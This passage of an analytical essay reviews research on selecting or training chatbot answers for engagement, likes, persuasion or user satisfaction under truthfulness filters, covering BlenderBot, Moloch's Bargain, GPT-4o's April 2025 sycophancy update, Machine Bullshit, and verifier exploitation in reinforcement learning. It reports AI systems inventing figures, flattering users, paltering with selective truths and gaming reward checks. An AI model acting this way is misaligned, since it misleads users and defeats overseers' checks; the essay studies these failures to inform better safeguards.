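Users may reply to an answer because it delighted or infuriated them, and a score that predicts replies can't distinguish the two. *Leveraging Implicit Feedback from Deployment Data in Dialogue* (Pang, Roller and colleagues, 2024) compared several such signals, using 3.1 million messages between users and BlenderBot, a public chatbot from Meta. For each signal, the researchers trained a classifier, drew 20 candidate replies from the chatbot, and chose the one the classifier scored highest. GPT-3.5 then labelled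 the chosen replies for undesirable traits, and its labels matched the researchers' own more than 90% of the time.

| Signal used to choose the reply | Controversial | Unfriendly | Insincere | Lead over original chatbot in human preference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original chatbot) | 17.0% | 9.0% | 20.0% | – |
| User replies at all | 24.5% | 12.5% | 21.0% | −1.0 points |
| User replies with at least 20 words | 17.0% | 12.5% | 20.0% | +12.0 points |
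| User replies joyfully, with at least 5 words | 8.5% | 6.0% | 22.5% | +9.5 points |

Selecting messages likely to get any reply produced the most controversial messages, and human judges liked the results no better than the original chatbot's messages. Pang and colleagues suggest that controversial messages may provoke the user into replying once more. Selecting for joyful replies halved the share of controversial messages. So whether engagement conflicts with another goal depends a good deal on which user response the developer counts as engagement.

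None of the signals is much evidence of truth. The nearest label is "insincere", which covers both deceit and replies that aren't serious about the conversation, and its rate hardly changed. With 200 replies for each signal, the difference between 20.0% and 22.5% is five replies. The original chatbot and the versions with a classifier may also differ for a reason unrelated to the signal, because Pang and colleagues drew their candidates with a sampling method meant to favour factual text.

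They also applied something close to a filter after the fact, leaving out every new reply that was off-topic, controversial, unfriendly or insincere. The lead of the 20-word signal then grew from 12 to about 16 points, and that of the joy signal from 9.5 to about 17, so these traits were evidently not why people preferred the new replies. A chain would differ slightly because it would replace a rejected reply with the next-best draft instead of dropping the case. The traits they filtered for also did not include factual error.

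### Invented numbers in social media posts

El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, measured something nearer to accuracy. They trained two open models with 8 billion parameters each, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, to write posts that would win likes:

1. The model writes two posts about a news article.
2. GPT-4o-mini plays 20 readers with different personalities, and each picks the post they would like.
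3. The model trains on the post that the majority picked.

In a second method, which El and Zou call text feedback, the model also learns to predict the readers' comments on the posts. They repeated the whole experiment with a second audience, described by age, sex, education, income and place of residence instead of by short biographies.

After the models were trained, GPT-4o checked posts about 1,024 new articles for numbers or other quantitative claims that were not in the article. El and Zou call such claims disinformation. In their example, an article reports at least 78 deaths in a bombing, and a trained model's post says 80.

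| Model | Audience | Before training | Trained on winning posts | Trained with text feedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | Biographies | 1.66% | 3.97% | 4.79% |
| Qwen | Demographic profiles | 2.70% | 2.38% | 4.79% |
| Llama | Biographies | 7.78% | 6.64% | 5.53% |
| Llama | Demographic profiles | 5.86% | 4.39% | 5.66% |

The paper's best-known figure, a 188.6% increase in disinformation, is the rise from 1.66% to 4.79% in the first row, or from about 17 posts to 49. The trained model in that row beat the untrained one in 57.5% of contests for likes. Llama, trained in the same way for the same audience, also won more likes but invented fewer numbers. The trained models won more likes than the untrained ones in all eight combinations of model, audience and method. The share of posts with invented numbers rose in three of these, all with Qwen, and fell in the other five.

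Some of these changes may be noise. The instructions to the untrained models did not mention either audience, so the two "before training" figures for each model should agree. They differ by 1 point for Qwen and 1.9 points for Llama, presumably because El and Zou sampled the posts again. Qwen's increases of 2.1 and 3.1 points under text feedback are well above its 1-point difference. Llama's largest fall, 2.25 points, is not much bigger than its 1.9-point difference, so it is weak evidence that training for likes made Llama more accurate.

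The measure can also flag a number that is true but missing from the article, and it misses false claims that contain no number. The checker's labels matched El and Zou's hand labels on 18 of 20 posts.

El and Zou had told the models to aim for the most likes "while staying faithful to the facts", but nothing enforced the instruction. The simulated readers saw the two posts without the article, so they couldn't notice that 78 had become 80, and a post with an invented figure could win and become a training example. A truthfulness filter would have discarded that post before the vote. The results therefore show that asking for truthfulness can fail when models are optimised for engagement, but they don't test a filter. El and Zou suggest that real users might punish fabrications because they know things the simulated readers don't.

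The pattern was more regular for sales pitches in the same experiment. The share of pitches that GPT-4o judged deceptive or unfair rose in all eight combinations, although from low levels, for example from 2.28% to 2.60% for Llama with text feedback. This was the only task El and Zou tested on people, who preferred the trained Llama's pitches in 520 of 925 comparisons. They did not test whether the gains in likes would also carry over to people.

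### Selecting for persuasion

The largest study of this kind optimised for persuasion, using the same selection step as a chain but no truth filter. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI*, had language models try to persuade almost 77,000 people in Britain to adopt positions on political issues. Participants rated their agreement from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation. In some conditions, the system drafted at least 12 replies at each turn, and a reward model trained on about 56,000 earlier conversations picked the one it predicted would change the person's mind most.

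With two open Llama models, best-of-N selection for persuasion added 2.3 points to a persuasive effect of 7.3 points and lowered the share of accurate claims by 2.2 percentage points, a small loss at this N. A language model with web search rated the claims, and its ratings correlated at 0.84 with those of professional fact-checkers. The gain in persuasion was smaller on commercial models, about 0.6 points on average, possibly because their drafts resemble one another and leave less to choose from.

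Instructions affected accuracy more than selection did. When Hackenburg and colleagues told the March 2025 version of GPT-4o to persuade with facts and evidence, it made about 25 checkable claims per conversation, and 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. They also estimated that a system combining every technique that increased persuasion would make 22.5 claims per conversation, of which nearly seven (30%) would be inaccurate. The average system in the study made 5.6 claims, of which about one (16%) was inaccurate.

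Hackenburg and colleagues found some evidence that falsehoods do not persuade better than facts. When they told the larger Llama model to use made-up information, its share of inaccurate claims rose by 2.5 points, but it did not become more persuasive. Across the study, conditions with more inaccurate claims were no more persuasive once the analysis accounted for the total number of claims. People seem to respond to the amount of information, and the systems that supply the most information are also less accurate.

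If true and false claims persuade equally well, a chain that discards the false ones need not make the remaining answers less persuasive. Accuracy and persuasion can also change independently. Fine-tuning the Llama models on successful conversations raised the share of accurate claims by 4.9 points and left persuasion about the same.

An answer with more claims has more chances to be wrong. If each claim is independently false 10% of the time, an answer with two claims contains a falsehood 19% of the time, and one with eight claims 57% of the time. Suppose a gate requires every claim to pass, and accepts all true claims and, like the best verifier described earlier, 36% of false ones. Among the answers that pass, about 8% of those with two claims contain a falsehood, and 27% of those with eight. If the second score favours answers with many claims, the chain outputs more falsehoods, even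 if that score never rewards a claim for being false.

Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, tested how the quantity of text affects persuasion. AI systems were 4.6 points more persuasive than elite competitive debaters, whose messages averaged 54 words against the AI's 294. The researchers then coached the debaters and, in a separate condition, made the AI write about as briefly and slowly as a person. Under those limits, the AI's lead over the coached debaters disappeared.

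The limits reduced the AI's persuasiveness by 4.2 points, but its conversations were about as long, at 6.4 turns instead of 6.5. By that measure, people were just as engaged by a much less persuasive system. A ten-turn cap on conversations may have hidden some difference, but the result suggests that findings on persuasion don't always apply to engagement.

A study of conspiracy theories favours accuracy more clearly, at least if the engagement that matters is sharing. *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) compared AI systems that argued for such theories with systems that argued against them. Both could change beliefs, but debunking produced more of the large changes and greatly improved the mock social media posts that participants wrote afterwards. Promoting conspiracies had little effect on the posts.

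Costello and colleagues also found that telling the model to give only accurate information made it far worse at promoting conspiracies. In El and Zou's experiment, a similar instruction did not stop Qwen from inventing more numbers. One likely reason is that El and Zou trained the model on whatever won the vote, which could gradually override the instruction. Another is that arguing for a false theory is hard without saying false things, whereas a social media post can win likes with or without an invented figure.

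### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI ran into a conflict of this kind in April 2025. On the 24th and 25th it released an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, and three days later it began to withdraw the update. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions. OpenAI gives its account of the cause in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025).

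OpenAI trains its models on several weighted reward signals at once. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, along with changes involving memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it separately. The company believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

The four answers about the brain show how small changes can add up. Under a weighted sum, the system picks the plain answer A as long as the weight on truth is above about 0.79, and the more engaging C below that. Suppose the weight starts at 0.85, and two changes each lower it by 0.04. Either change alone leaves it at 0.81, where the system still picks A, so testing the changes one at a time would find nothing wrong. Together they lower it to 0.77, and the system switches to C.

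If a gate had been in place, adding a user-feedback score to the ranking would not have lowered the bar for the property the gate checks. But a gate needs a verifier for the right property, and OpenAI's pre-release checks did not include a test for sycophancy. Its standard evaluations generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried the model seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but the company released it because of the positive signals from users.

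OpenAI has since said that it will treat problems such as hallucination and deception as grounds for blocking a launch, "even when metrics like A/B testing look good". In effect, this policy filters whole models, and user preference matters only among those that pass.

The episode is a documented failure of weighting, but it is less certain that the thumbs ratings caused it, because OpenAI changed several things together and called its explanation an early assessment. OpenAI also published no figures on accuracy. A sycophantic answer can be false, as when it agrees with a user's mistake, but it can also be unwarranted praise, which a fact-checker would have trouble marking wrong.

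### Whether lasting satisfaction rewards accuracy

One reply is that these systems optimised for the wrong kind of engagement. A person who acts on a false answer may regret it and stop using the assistant, so a company that measured satisfaction over months would have a reason to prefer true answers. OpenAI's first explanation of the GPT-4o update was similar. *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), a thread on OpenAI's community forum, quotes the company's statement that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and had not fully considered how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time.

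Chai's results support part of the reply, because they show that quick and slow measures can rank systems differently. A developer looking only at conversation length would have picked the reward model that predicted whether users would continue, but retention after thirty days was lowest with that model. The reward models that did better on retention took into account whether users asked for a different response, which is a sign of dissatisfaction. But people on that app wanted entertaining characters, and their reasons for coming back may have had nothing to do with accuracy.

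For retention to reward truth, users have to find out that an answer was false. Suppose that a false but engaging answer raises the chance that a user returns tomorrow by g, compared with the best true answer. The user later discovers the falsehood with probability d, and a discovery lowers the chance of further visits by l. Counting both kinds of visit equally, the long-term measure favours the true answer only if

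d × l > g.

With g = 0.05 and l = 0.25, users would have to discover more than one falsehood in five. That seems plausible for a wrong train time or a recipe that fails. But someone who hears that people use ten per cent of their brains may repeat it for decades without discovering that it is false.

The persuasion experiments give little reason to expect that people will notice false claims on their own. Costello and colleagues conclude that people are not inherently less susceptible to misleading AI than to informative AI. Corrections later undid the belief in conspiracies, but the researchers had to supply those corrections. In the 2025 study by Hackenburg and colleagues, between 36% and 42% of GPT-4o's effect on opinions remained after a month. That range covers both accurate and inaccurate arguments, so it can't show whether the effect of false claims fades sooner.

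In the GPT-4o case, wider use exposed the model's flattery within days, after a small test had missed it. OpenAI watched early usage and user feedback, and by the Sunday after the release it had decided that the model was not behaving as intended. But users can see flattery in the reply itself, while a wrong date or an invented death toll looks just like a correct one. A user who has no reason to check it will rate the answer the same way in a month as on the first day.

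Slow measures are also hard to optimise directly. Chai had to keep each group of users on one system for thirty days to get a single retention figure, but it could label every message by whether the user continued or asked for another reply. The company therefore trained its reward models on these quick labels and used retention to compare the finished systems. A developer of a truthfulness chain could also use retention to choose between engagement scores, but it would show a benefit only from avoiding the kinds of error that users eventually catch.

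## Engaging answers that mislead without false statements

In the cases so far, falsehoods reached users because a filter missed them or because there was no filter. Now suppose the truthfulness filter is perfect: it rejects every answer that contains a false statement and accepts all others. Users never read a false statement, but they can still end up with false beliefs, because the filter checks only what an answer states, and the system sends the most engaging answer that passes, even if it is misleading.

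### Four true summaries of one drug trial

Imagine a trial in which 10,000 people take a new heart drug for three years and another 10,000 take a placebo.

| Outcome | Drug | Placebo |
|---|---|---|
| Heart attack | 150 | 200 |
| Serious bleeding | 200 | 100 |
| Death from any cause | 301 | 299 |
| Heart attack, among the 1,000 people under 55 in each group | 4 | 10 |

The researchers looked at twelve subgroups, and the drug did best in people under 55. A user asks an assistant whether the drug works, and the generator drafts four summaries. Suppose the engagement model scores them as follows.

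| Name | Summary | Engagement | What a reader may wrongly conclude |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full | Over three years, 1.5% of people on the drug had a heart attack, against 2% on placebo. Serious bleeding affected 2% on the drug and 1% on placebo. About as many people died in each group. | 0.35 | – |
| Quarter | People on the drug had a quarter fewer heart attacks. | 0.60 | The drug helps one person in four and has no serious risks |
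| Under-55s | Among people under 55, those on the drug had 60% fewer heart attacks. | 0.85 | The drug works especially well in younger people |
| Bleeding | Serious bleeding was twice as common on the drug. | 0.80 | The drug does only harm |

Every sentence in the table of summaries is true. The Quarter summary omits how rare heart attacks were. For every 200 people who take the drug for three years, there is one fewer heart attack and two more cases of serious bleeding. The Under-55s summary is based on just 14 heart attacks. Even if the drug did nothing for people under 55, chance would put at least 10 of the 14 in the placebo group about 9% of the time. With twelve subgroups to look at, a result like this in at least one of them is unsurprising.

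With a perfect filter, it no longer matters how the developer combines the scores. All four summaries have a truth score of 1, so a gate, a product, strict priority for truth, and any weighted sum that gives engagement some weight all choose Under-55s. Generating more drafts makes it more likely that one of them is Under-55s.

These engagement scores are invented. Patients who have to decide whether to take the drug might respond best to Full, and an engagement model trained on them could rank it first. The example shows only that a truth filter does not prevent the model from ranking another answer above Full.

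### Misleading with true statements

Paltering means misleading someone with true statements. *Machine Bullshit* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an assistant that tells a customer about an investment fund's strong past returns but omits its high risks.

Their definition, like most, includes an intention to mislead. That requirement fits a chain badly, because the generator may write Under-55s as one of many drafts, with no aim, and the engagement model then picks it for its score. Under the judging instructions in *Confidently Deceptive* (2026), a study of deception in language models, withheld information counts as deceptive only if there is evidence of an attempt to create or preserve a false impression. A judge who followed them might well decide that Under-55s is not deceptive, although the reader would be just as misinformed as if the deception were intended.

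The conspiracy experiments described earlier also tested how far mostly true statements can mislead. Costello and colleagues told GPT-4o to argue for a conspiracy theory using only accurate claims. A fact-checking model rated 5.9% of its claims false, compared with 22.8% without the accuracy instruction. Participants' belief in the theory still rose by 4.6 points out of 100, compared with 11.9 without the instruction. About nine in ten of the theories were false.

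Part of the drop came from the 15% of conversations in which the model did not argue for the theory, often because the facts led it to argue against it. When it did argue for the theory, it kept 64% of its usual effect. In the quarter of conversations with the most accurate claims, belief rose by 5.1 points.

Costello and colleagues distinguish local truth (each claim is true) from global truth (the conclusion the claims support is true). A perfect truth filter guarantees only local truth. Their instruction didn't stop every false claim, so the few that remained may account for some of the effect. They also told the model to persuade people. The experiment is good evidence that selected facts can make people believe something false, but it doesn't show that an engagement score would select those facts.

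### A shopping assistant trained to satisfy users

Liang and colleagues class paltering as one of four categories of "bullshit", the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's term for speech made without regard for its truth. A perfect truth filter would stop only some bullshit.

| Category | Example | Would it pass a perfect truth filter? |
|---|---|---|
| Empty rhetoric | A red car combines style, charm and adventure | Usually, because it contains little to check |
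| Weasel words | A product may improve results in some cases | Usually, because such a weak claim is rarely false |
| Paltering | A fund has had strong returns, with no mention of its risks | Yes |
| Unverified claims | A drone service greatly reduces delivery times, with no evidence given | Only if the claim happens to be true |

In their main experiment, Liang and colleagues controlled the information an assistant had and measured what it claimed. In a simulated online shop, a user sees three products with their prices and asks which of them have a particular feature. The assistant's private information indicates that the cheapest product has the feature, indicates that it lacks the feature, or doesn't indicate either. The researchers ran 1,200 scenarios under each condition, both before and after training the assistant on feedback about user satisfaction. Another language model classified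 the assistant's claims. The table shows how often Llama-3-8b, a small open model, claimed that the cheapest product had the feature.

| Assistant's information | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Product has the feature | 87.5% | 97.8% |
| No information | 20.9% | 84.5% |
| Product lacks the feature | 11.8% | 67.9% |

Liang and colleagues measured the association between facts and claims with Cramér's V, which is 0 when the two are unrelated and 1 when they match perfectly. The value fell from 0.575 to 0.269. When they separately tested the model's beliefs about the product, the results suggested that it had mostly stopped reporting the facts rather than become much more confused about them.

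A perfect filter would remove much of this problem by rejecting every claim that a product has a feature it lacks. A claim made without information would pass only if it happened to be true. The fall in association is therefore evidence that optimising for satisfaction can produce false claims, as also happened in other experiments on engagement. But it is little evidence about true claims that mislead.

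The results on paltering are more relevant here. After training, paltering rose by 57.8% in the shop scenarios, and more than 80% of responses got the top satisfaction rating. Paltering rose by only about 8% in a set of scenarios covering 100 kinds of assistant, and by about 4% in a set of political questions.

Liang and colleagues also estimated how each category affected the value that users got from their purchases. With the other categories held fixed, paltering lowered that value by 0.49 on the study's scale before training and by 0.89 after it. The loss from unverified claims hardly changed, from 0.58 to 0.53. After training, paltering was the most harmful of the four categories, and it is also the one a filter for false statements is least able to catch.

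It's unclear how much of this paltering would get past a perfect truthfulness filter. In one of the paper's examples, a shopper needs a vacuum cleaner with a HEPA filter. The trained assistant recommends the cheapest one, whose filter type it doesn't know, and never mentions that the machine is heavy and noisy. But it also calls the machine popular with customers, which nothing in its information supports.

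People also find paltering hard to recognise. Ten participants judged each of 30 conversations, and their agreement on paltering was 0.11 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. They couldn't see the assistant's private information, so they often couldn't have known what the assistant had omitted. The language model that produced the paltering figures gave the same verdict as most participants in 70% of cases. In a second study, participants agreed with the model's verdicts on paltering in 92% of individual judgments, but they had read its reasoning first, which Liang and colleagues acknowledge probably influenced them.

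The closest later test gave mixed results. *Evaluating & Reducing Deceptive Dialogue From Language Models with Multi-turn RL* (Abdulhai, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) measured how far a speaker moves a simulated listener's beliefs away from the facts, with higher scores meaning more misleading. It compared Llama models before and after the developer's instruction tuning, which includes training on human preferences. When the speaker was selling a house, tuning raised the score from 0.37 to 0.49 for the 8-billion-parameter model and from 0.20 to 0.67 for the 70-billion-parameter model. When the speaker was a nutritionist advising a patient, tuning lowered the scores from 0.44 to 0.13 and from 0.52 to 0.33, respectively.

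This fits the idea that training for approval makes a model more misleading mainly when the facts are unwelcome, as they often are in a sale. But it is only a partial check on *Machine Bullshit*, because instruction tuning involves more than optimising for satisfaction, and the score includes false beliefs caused by either false statements or omissions.

### Vaccine stories and borderline posts on Facebook

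Facebook resembles a chain of this kind. It removes posts that break its rules, and what people tend to engage with affects how widely the remaining posts spread. On a November 2018 press call, chief executive Mark Zuckerberg said that people engage more with content as it gets closer to what the company prohibits, and that this "seems to be true regardless of where we set our policy lines" (Facebook, 2018).

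If the same holds for truth, a stricter filter wouldn't solve the problem, because the most engaging answers would be those just inside the new line, such as exaggerations and insinuations that stop short of a false statement. However, Zuckerberg was describing rules on matters such as hate speech, bullying and nudity, and he gave no figures. Facebook responded by reducing the distribution of borderline posts, which changes the ranking instead of the line.

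A study of vaccine stories on Facebook comes closer to truth. Allen, Watts and Rand (2024), in *Quantifying the impact of misinformation and vaccine-skeptical content on Facebook*, estimated how 13,206 links about COVID-19 vaccines affected people's intention to get vaccinated. MIT Sloan's *Misleading COVID-19 headlines from mainstream sources did more harm on Facebook* (2024), a summary from the university of two of the authors, describes the method:

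1. Show survey participants headlines from 130 vaccine stories and measure how each one changes their intention to get vaccinated.
2. Use those results, with ratings from other participants and a language-processing model, to predict the effect of each of the 13,206 links.
3. Combine the predicted effect of each link with the number of Facebook users who saw it.

The links received 2.7 billion views in the first three months of the vaccine rollout. Posts that fact-checkers had flagged as misinformation received about 8 million of those views, or 0.3%. Each view of a flagged post discouraged vaccination more than a view of an unflagged one. But many more people saw the unflagged vaccine-sceptical stories, so in total those stories reduced vaccination intentions 46 times as much.

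The most viewed story, with 54.9 million views, was a mainstream newspaper's article about a doctor who died two weeks after a vaccination. The article acknowledged that the cause of death was uncertain, but the headline implied that the vaccine was probably responsible, and most people on social media never open the article. The headline has the same flaw as Quarter in the drug example, since it omits how many vaccinated people would have died within two weeks anyway.

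The study is strong evidence that a filter for outright falsehood can leave most of the influence on people's beliefs in place. It is weaker evidence about what selecting for engagement favors, because a story's reach also depends on its publisher's audience, and flagged posts may have had few views partly because Facebook was limiting them. Some unflagged posts may also have been false, since fact-checkers can't examine every post. Finally, the study predicted changes in people's intentions to get vaccinated rather than counting how many went unvaccinated.

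### Would a sceptical reader see through omissions?

Economists have an argument that omissions of this kind shouldn't work. Grossman (1981), in a paper on warranties and the disclosure of product quality, and Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, each published a version. Suppose a seller knows a product's quality, which is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100. The seller can prove the quality or stay silent, but can't lie. The buyer knows all this except the quality itself.

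1. If every seller stayed silent, the buyer would expect a quality of 50.
2. Sellers with a quality above 50 would therefore prove it.
3. The buyer would then expect silent sellers to have a quality between 0 and 50, or 25 on average.
4. Sellers with a quality above 25 would therefore prove it too.
5. The same reasoning lowers the cut-off to 12.5, then 6.25, and so on, until only the worst sellers gain nothing by speaking.

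In the end the buyer treats silence as proof of the worst. One of the argument's main assumptions is that lying is impossible, which a perfect truth filter guarantees. A reader of Quarter who reasoned like this buyer would notice that it doesn't mention side effects and conclude that they must be bad, so omitting them would achieve nothing.

The other assumptions fit a chat assistant less well. One is that the reader knows what the assistant could have disclosed. Most people know that drugs can have side effects, but few would think to ask how many subgroups the researchers looked at. Another is that the reader knows which way the sender is biased. A seller wants to raise the buyer's opinion of the product, but an engagement score could favour Under-55s for one user and Bleeding for another. A reader who assumed that every omission hides bad news about the drug would therefore misjudge Bleeding.

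Answers also omit harmless facts to save space, and the more often they do, the less a reader can infer from an omission. Suppose that 20% of drugs have a serious side effect and that summaries of those drugs never mention safety. If summaries of safe drugs also leave it out half the time, a reader who finds no mention of safety should raise the probability of a serious side effect from 20% to only 33%. If summaries of safe drugs leave it out just 5% of the time, the probability rises to 83%.

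Even in a game designed to meet the theory's assumptions, people do not reason as it predicts. In *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, Jin, Luca and Martin (2021) had senders decide whether to reveal private information to receivers. Senders revealed favourable information and withheld unfavourable information, but many receivers weren't sceptical enough when information was withheld unless they got repeated feedback. A VoxEU column on voluntary disclosure concludes that policymakers should help customers understand what it means when information is withheld.

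Users of an assistant rarely get such feedback. Someone who reads Quarter and takes the drug will probably have neither a heart attack nor serious bleeding, so they will learn nothing about what the summary omitted. Unlike someone reading a headline, the user can ask about side effects and a truthful assistant can't deny them, which helps people who already know what to ask.

### Checking for omissions

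A developer could extend the filter to reject answers that omit something important, but checking claims one at a time won't catch these omissions. *Towards Effective Extraction and Evaluation of Factual Claims* (2025) argues that, in fact-checking, missing context matters only if adding it would change the verdict on a claim from true to false or the reverse. That standard is sensible for judging a claim, but it wouldn't flag Quarter, which stays true when the bleeding figures are added.

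A check for omissions therefore needs a source of facts besides the answer. *What's Left Unsaid?* (2026), a benchmark of news previews that mislead by omission, uses the full article. Annotators for *AuditFraudBench* (2026) looked for passages in company reports that misled investors without being false in isolation. For example, a company might attribute its growth to customer demand and omit that it had recorded sales too early. The annotators could recognise such passages because they had evidence from later enforcement cases, whereas a gate has to check an answer before anyone has investigated.

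*RCMN* (2026) tested how well models can judge misleading public messages given only the claim and its context. The models could often identify how readers were likely to interpret a message and what emotion it would arouse. They were much less reliable at identifying how the message misled, especially when that depended on omitted information.

The other drafts in a chain may contain facts that the chosen one omits. If several accepted drafts mention bleeding and the most engaging one doesn't, the system could treat that as a warning. This would fail for facts the generator rarely includes, which might be the case with the number of subgroups.

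The gate also needs a rule for which omissions matter, because every answer leaves something out. In the judging instructions for *AgentDecept* (2026), a benchmark of deception by AI agents, an omission counts as concealment only if the agent knew the fact, the fact was material, and leaving it out would reasonably give the user a false understanding. Brevity and harmless omissions don't count. These conditions are reasonable, but a verifier has to judge each of them, and judges are more likely to disagree about whether a fact is material than about whether 150 people had heart attacks.

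In a narrow field, a checklist can replace much of that judgment. A gate for drug trials could require the share of people in each group who had the main outcome, the rates of any serious harms, and a comparison of deaths. Of the four summaries, only Full would pass. But ranking by engagement could still favor some complete answers over others because of their emphasis. One might open with a 60% reduction among younger people and give the bleeding figures in its last line.

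### Checking what readers come to believe

A gate could instead test what the reader believes after reading an answer. In MIT Sloan's summary of the vaccine study, Rand advises headline writers to ask whether a headline is "likely to cause inaccurate perceptions" as well as whether it is false. Abdulhai and colleagues turn a similar idea into a score, which they call belief misalignment. Let φᵢ be 1 if statement i is true and 0 if it is false, and let bᵢ be the probability that the listener gives it. If the speaker sends n messages, the score is

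(1/n) × (sum of |φᵢ − bᵢ| after the conversation − sum of |φᵢ − bᵢ| before it).

A positive score means the listener ended up further from the truth. Abdulhai and colleagues compared this score with human ratings of how deceptive 60 conversations were. The correlation was 0.79, compared with 0.61 for a count of false statements. One would expect this if people care about being misled as well as about being told falsehoods, though 60 conversations is a small sample.

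Used as a gate, the score could still pass Quarter. Suppose a reader's beliefs about the drug change as follows.

| Statement | True? | Belief before | After Quarter | After Full |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The drug lowers the risk of a heart attack | Yes | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| The drug raises the risk of serious bleeding | Yes | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.9 |
| The drug lowers the risk of death | No | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.1 |
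| Total error | | 1.7 | 1.6 | 0.3 |

After reading Quarter, the reader is more wrong about both bleeding and death. But the total error has fallen slightly, because the reader has learned that the drug prevents heart attacks. The gain offsets the losses, as it can in a weighted sum of truth and engagement. A stricter gate could reject any answer that makes a reader more wrong about any important statement, but someone would have to list those statements, including ones readers might infer from the answer, and know which are true.

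The gate also needs a model of the reader. Abdulhai and colleagues used a language model as a naive listener that generally trusts what the speaker states. If such a listener ignores whatever the speaker leaves out, its belief about bleeding stays at 0.3 and the gate misses part of the harm. A listener that reasons like the buyer in Milgrom's argument would suspect a bleeding risk, and the gate would then rate Quarter as less misleading than it is for most people. A cardiologist who reads Quarter will wonder about bleeding and a patient may not, so the gate's result depends on which of them the model imitates.

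## Filters and secondary scores as training rewards

The gates described so far, including those that model a reader's beliefs, can only reject drafts that a generator has already written. A developer can also use the same scores to train the generator. The main training experiments below use GRPO (group relative policy optimisation) or a close variant, which repeats four steps:

1. Draw a group of answers to one prompt from the current generator.
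2. Compute a reward for each answer.
3. Subtract the group's average reward from each reward.
4. Adjust the generator so that answers with above-average rewards become more likely and the others less likely.

After training, the developer may send users a single draft from the generator without filtering it for truthfulness. Training makes the generator write fewer of the falsehoods the filter rejects, but any it still writes will reach users.

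### Adding the scores or gating them

Suppose a developer compares two generators. The lively one gives true answers 70% of the time and has an engagement score of 0.9. The careful one gives true answers 90% of the time and has an engagement score of 0.4. Let T be 1 for a true answer and 0 for a false one, and let E be its engagement. An additive reward is 0.6T + 0.4E. A gated reward is T × (0.6 + 0.4E), so a false answer gets a reward of 0. The table gives the average rewards, assuming each generator's true and false answers are equally engaging.

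| Reward | Lively generator | Careful generator |
|---|---|---|
| Additive | 0.78 | 0.70 |
| Gated | 0.672 | 0.684 |
| Gated, with the lively generator's engagement at 1.0 | 0.70 | 0.684 |
| Gated, with a verifier that accepts 36% of falsehoods | 0.776 | 0.711 |

The lively generator scores higher under the additive reward because its extra engagement adds 0.20 and its extra falsehoods subtract only 0.12. Gating reverses the order by a small margin. If the lively generator's engagement rises above about 0.94, it scores higher under gating too.

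A gated reward doesn't give truth strict priority, even when a false answer earns 0 and a true one at least 0.6. Within a group of answers to one prompt, a perfect gate puts every true answer above every false one. But training raises the average reward over many prompts, and a livelier style can raise that average even if it causes some extra errors.

Raising α, the fixed part of the reward, helps. Suppose a true answer with engagement score E earns α + (1 − α)E. If α is above 0.78, a generator whose answers are true 90% of the time earns more on average than one whose answers are true 70% of the time, however engaging either is. The same guarantee for 90% against 89% requires α above 0.989, and engagement then hardly affects the reward.

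The last row of the table uses the false-acceptance rate of the best fact-checker described earlier and assumes that the gate accepts every true answer. The lively generator scores well above the careful one because it writes more falsehoods and gains more from the gate's mistakes. The careful generator would score higher only if the gate accepted fewer than about 5.7% of falsehoods.

### How training changes what reaches the gate

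The gate's false-acceptance rate changes during training, even if the verifier stays the same. Suppose that 70% of a generator's drafts are true, 27% are false and rejected, and 3% are false but accepted, so the gate accepts 10% of false drafts. Suppose also that true drafts have an engagement score of 0.4 and the accepted false ones 0.9, so their gated rewards are 0.76 and 0.96. In a simple model of training, each round multiplies each draft's probability by e raised to the power of its reward, then rescales the probabilities to add up to 1.

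| Rounds of training | Drafts that are true | Drafts that pass the gate | False drafts that pass the gate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 70% | 73% | 10% |
| 2 | 87% | 93% | 43% |
| 5 | 89% | 99% | 93% |
| 10 | 76% | 100% | 100% |
| 20 | 30% | 100% | 100% |

At first, training removes the falsehoods that the gate can detect, so the generator becomes more truthful. By the tenth round, the gate accepts nearly all the remaining falsehoods, and they are becoming more common because they are more engaging. A developer who watched only the pass rate would see steady improvement throughout.

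If the false drafts that pass the gate were no more engaging than the true ones, training with the gate would reduce the share of false drafts from 30% to about 4% and keep it there. As with selection at inference time, the result depends on whether the false drafts that pass are more engaging than the true ones.

A real generator can also learn to write kinds of falsehood it rarely or never wrote before. Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards*, argue that a faulty check only adds noise when it evaluates a fixed set of answers, but becomes an incentive when it supplies the reward. They tested their own verifier, which checks answers to questions about images, on 1,000 ordinary answers and 1,000 deliberately bad ones.

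In the verifier, a language model extracts a value from the answer without seeing the correct value, and a program compares the two. The verifier's accuracy on ordinary answers was 95.0%, and 94.6% when the language model could see the correct value and the image. But on answers designed to fool the verifier, this access raised the rate of undeserved credit from 18.0% to 22.4%. A developer who tested only on ordinary answers would have had little reason to prefer either version, although a generator in training could exploit the difference repeatedly.

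### Rewarding factual precision

*Learning to Reason for Factuality* comes closest to training with a truthfulness score and a second score. Its reward is additive. For an answer with n claims, of which web searches support s, the reward is

s / (n + 1) + λ × ln(1 + s) + μ × w.

The first term is close to factual precision, the second rewards detail, and the third rewards general quality and relevance. The value of w is 1 if a language model prefers the answer over one from the original generator, and 0 otherwise. The developer sets the weights λ and μ. An answer in the wrong format gets a reward of −1.

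Setting both weights to zero trains for precision alone, which produced the accurate but less relevant answers described earlier. The table compares this setting with others, using averages over six sets of factual questions. The generator was Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, and the win rate is the share of comparisons in which GPT-4o preferred the trained generator's answer to the original generator's.

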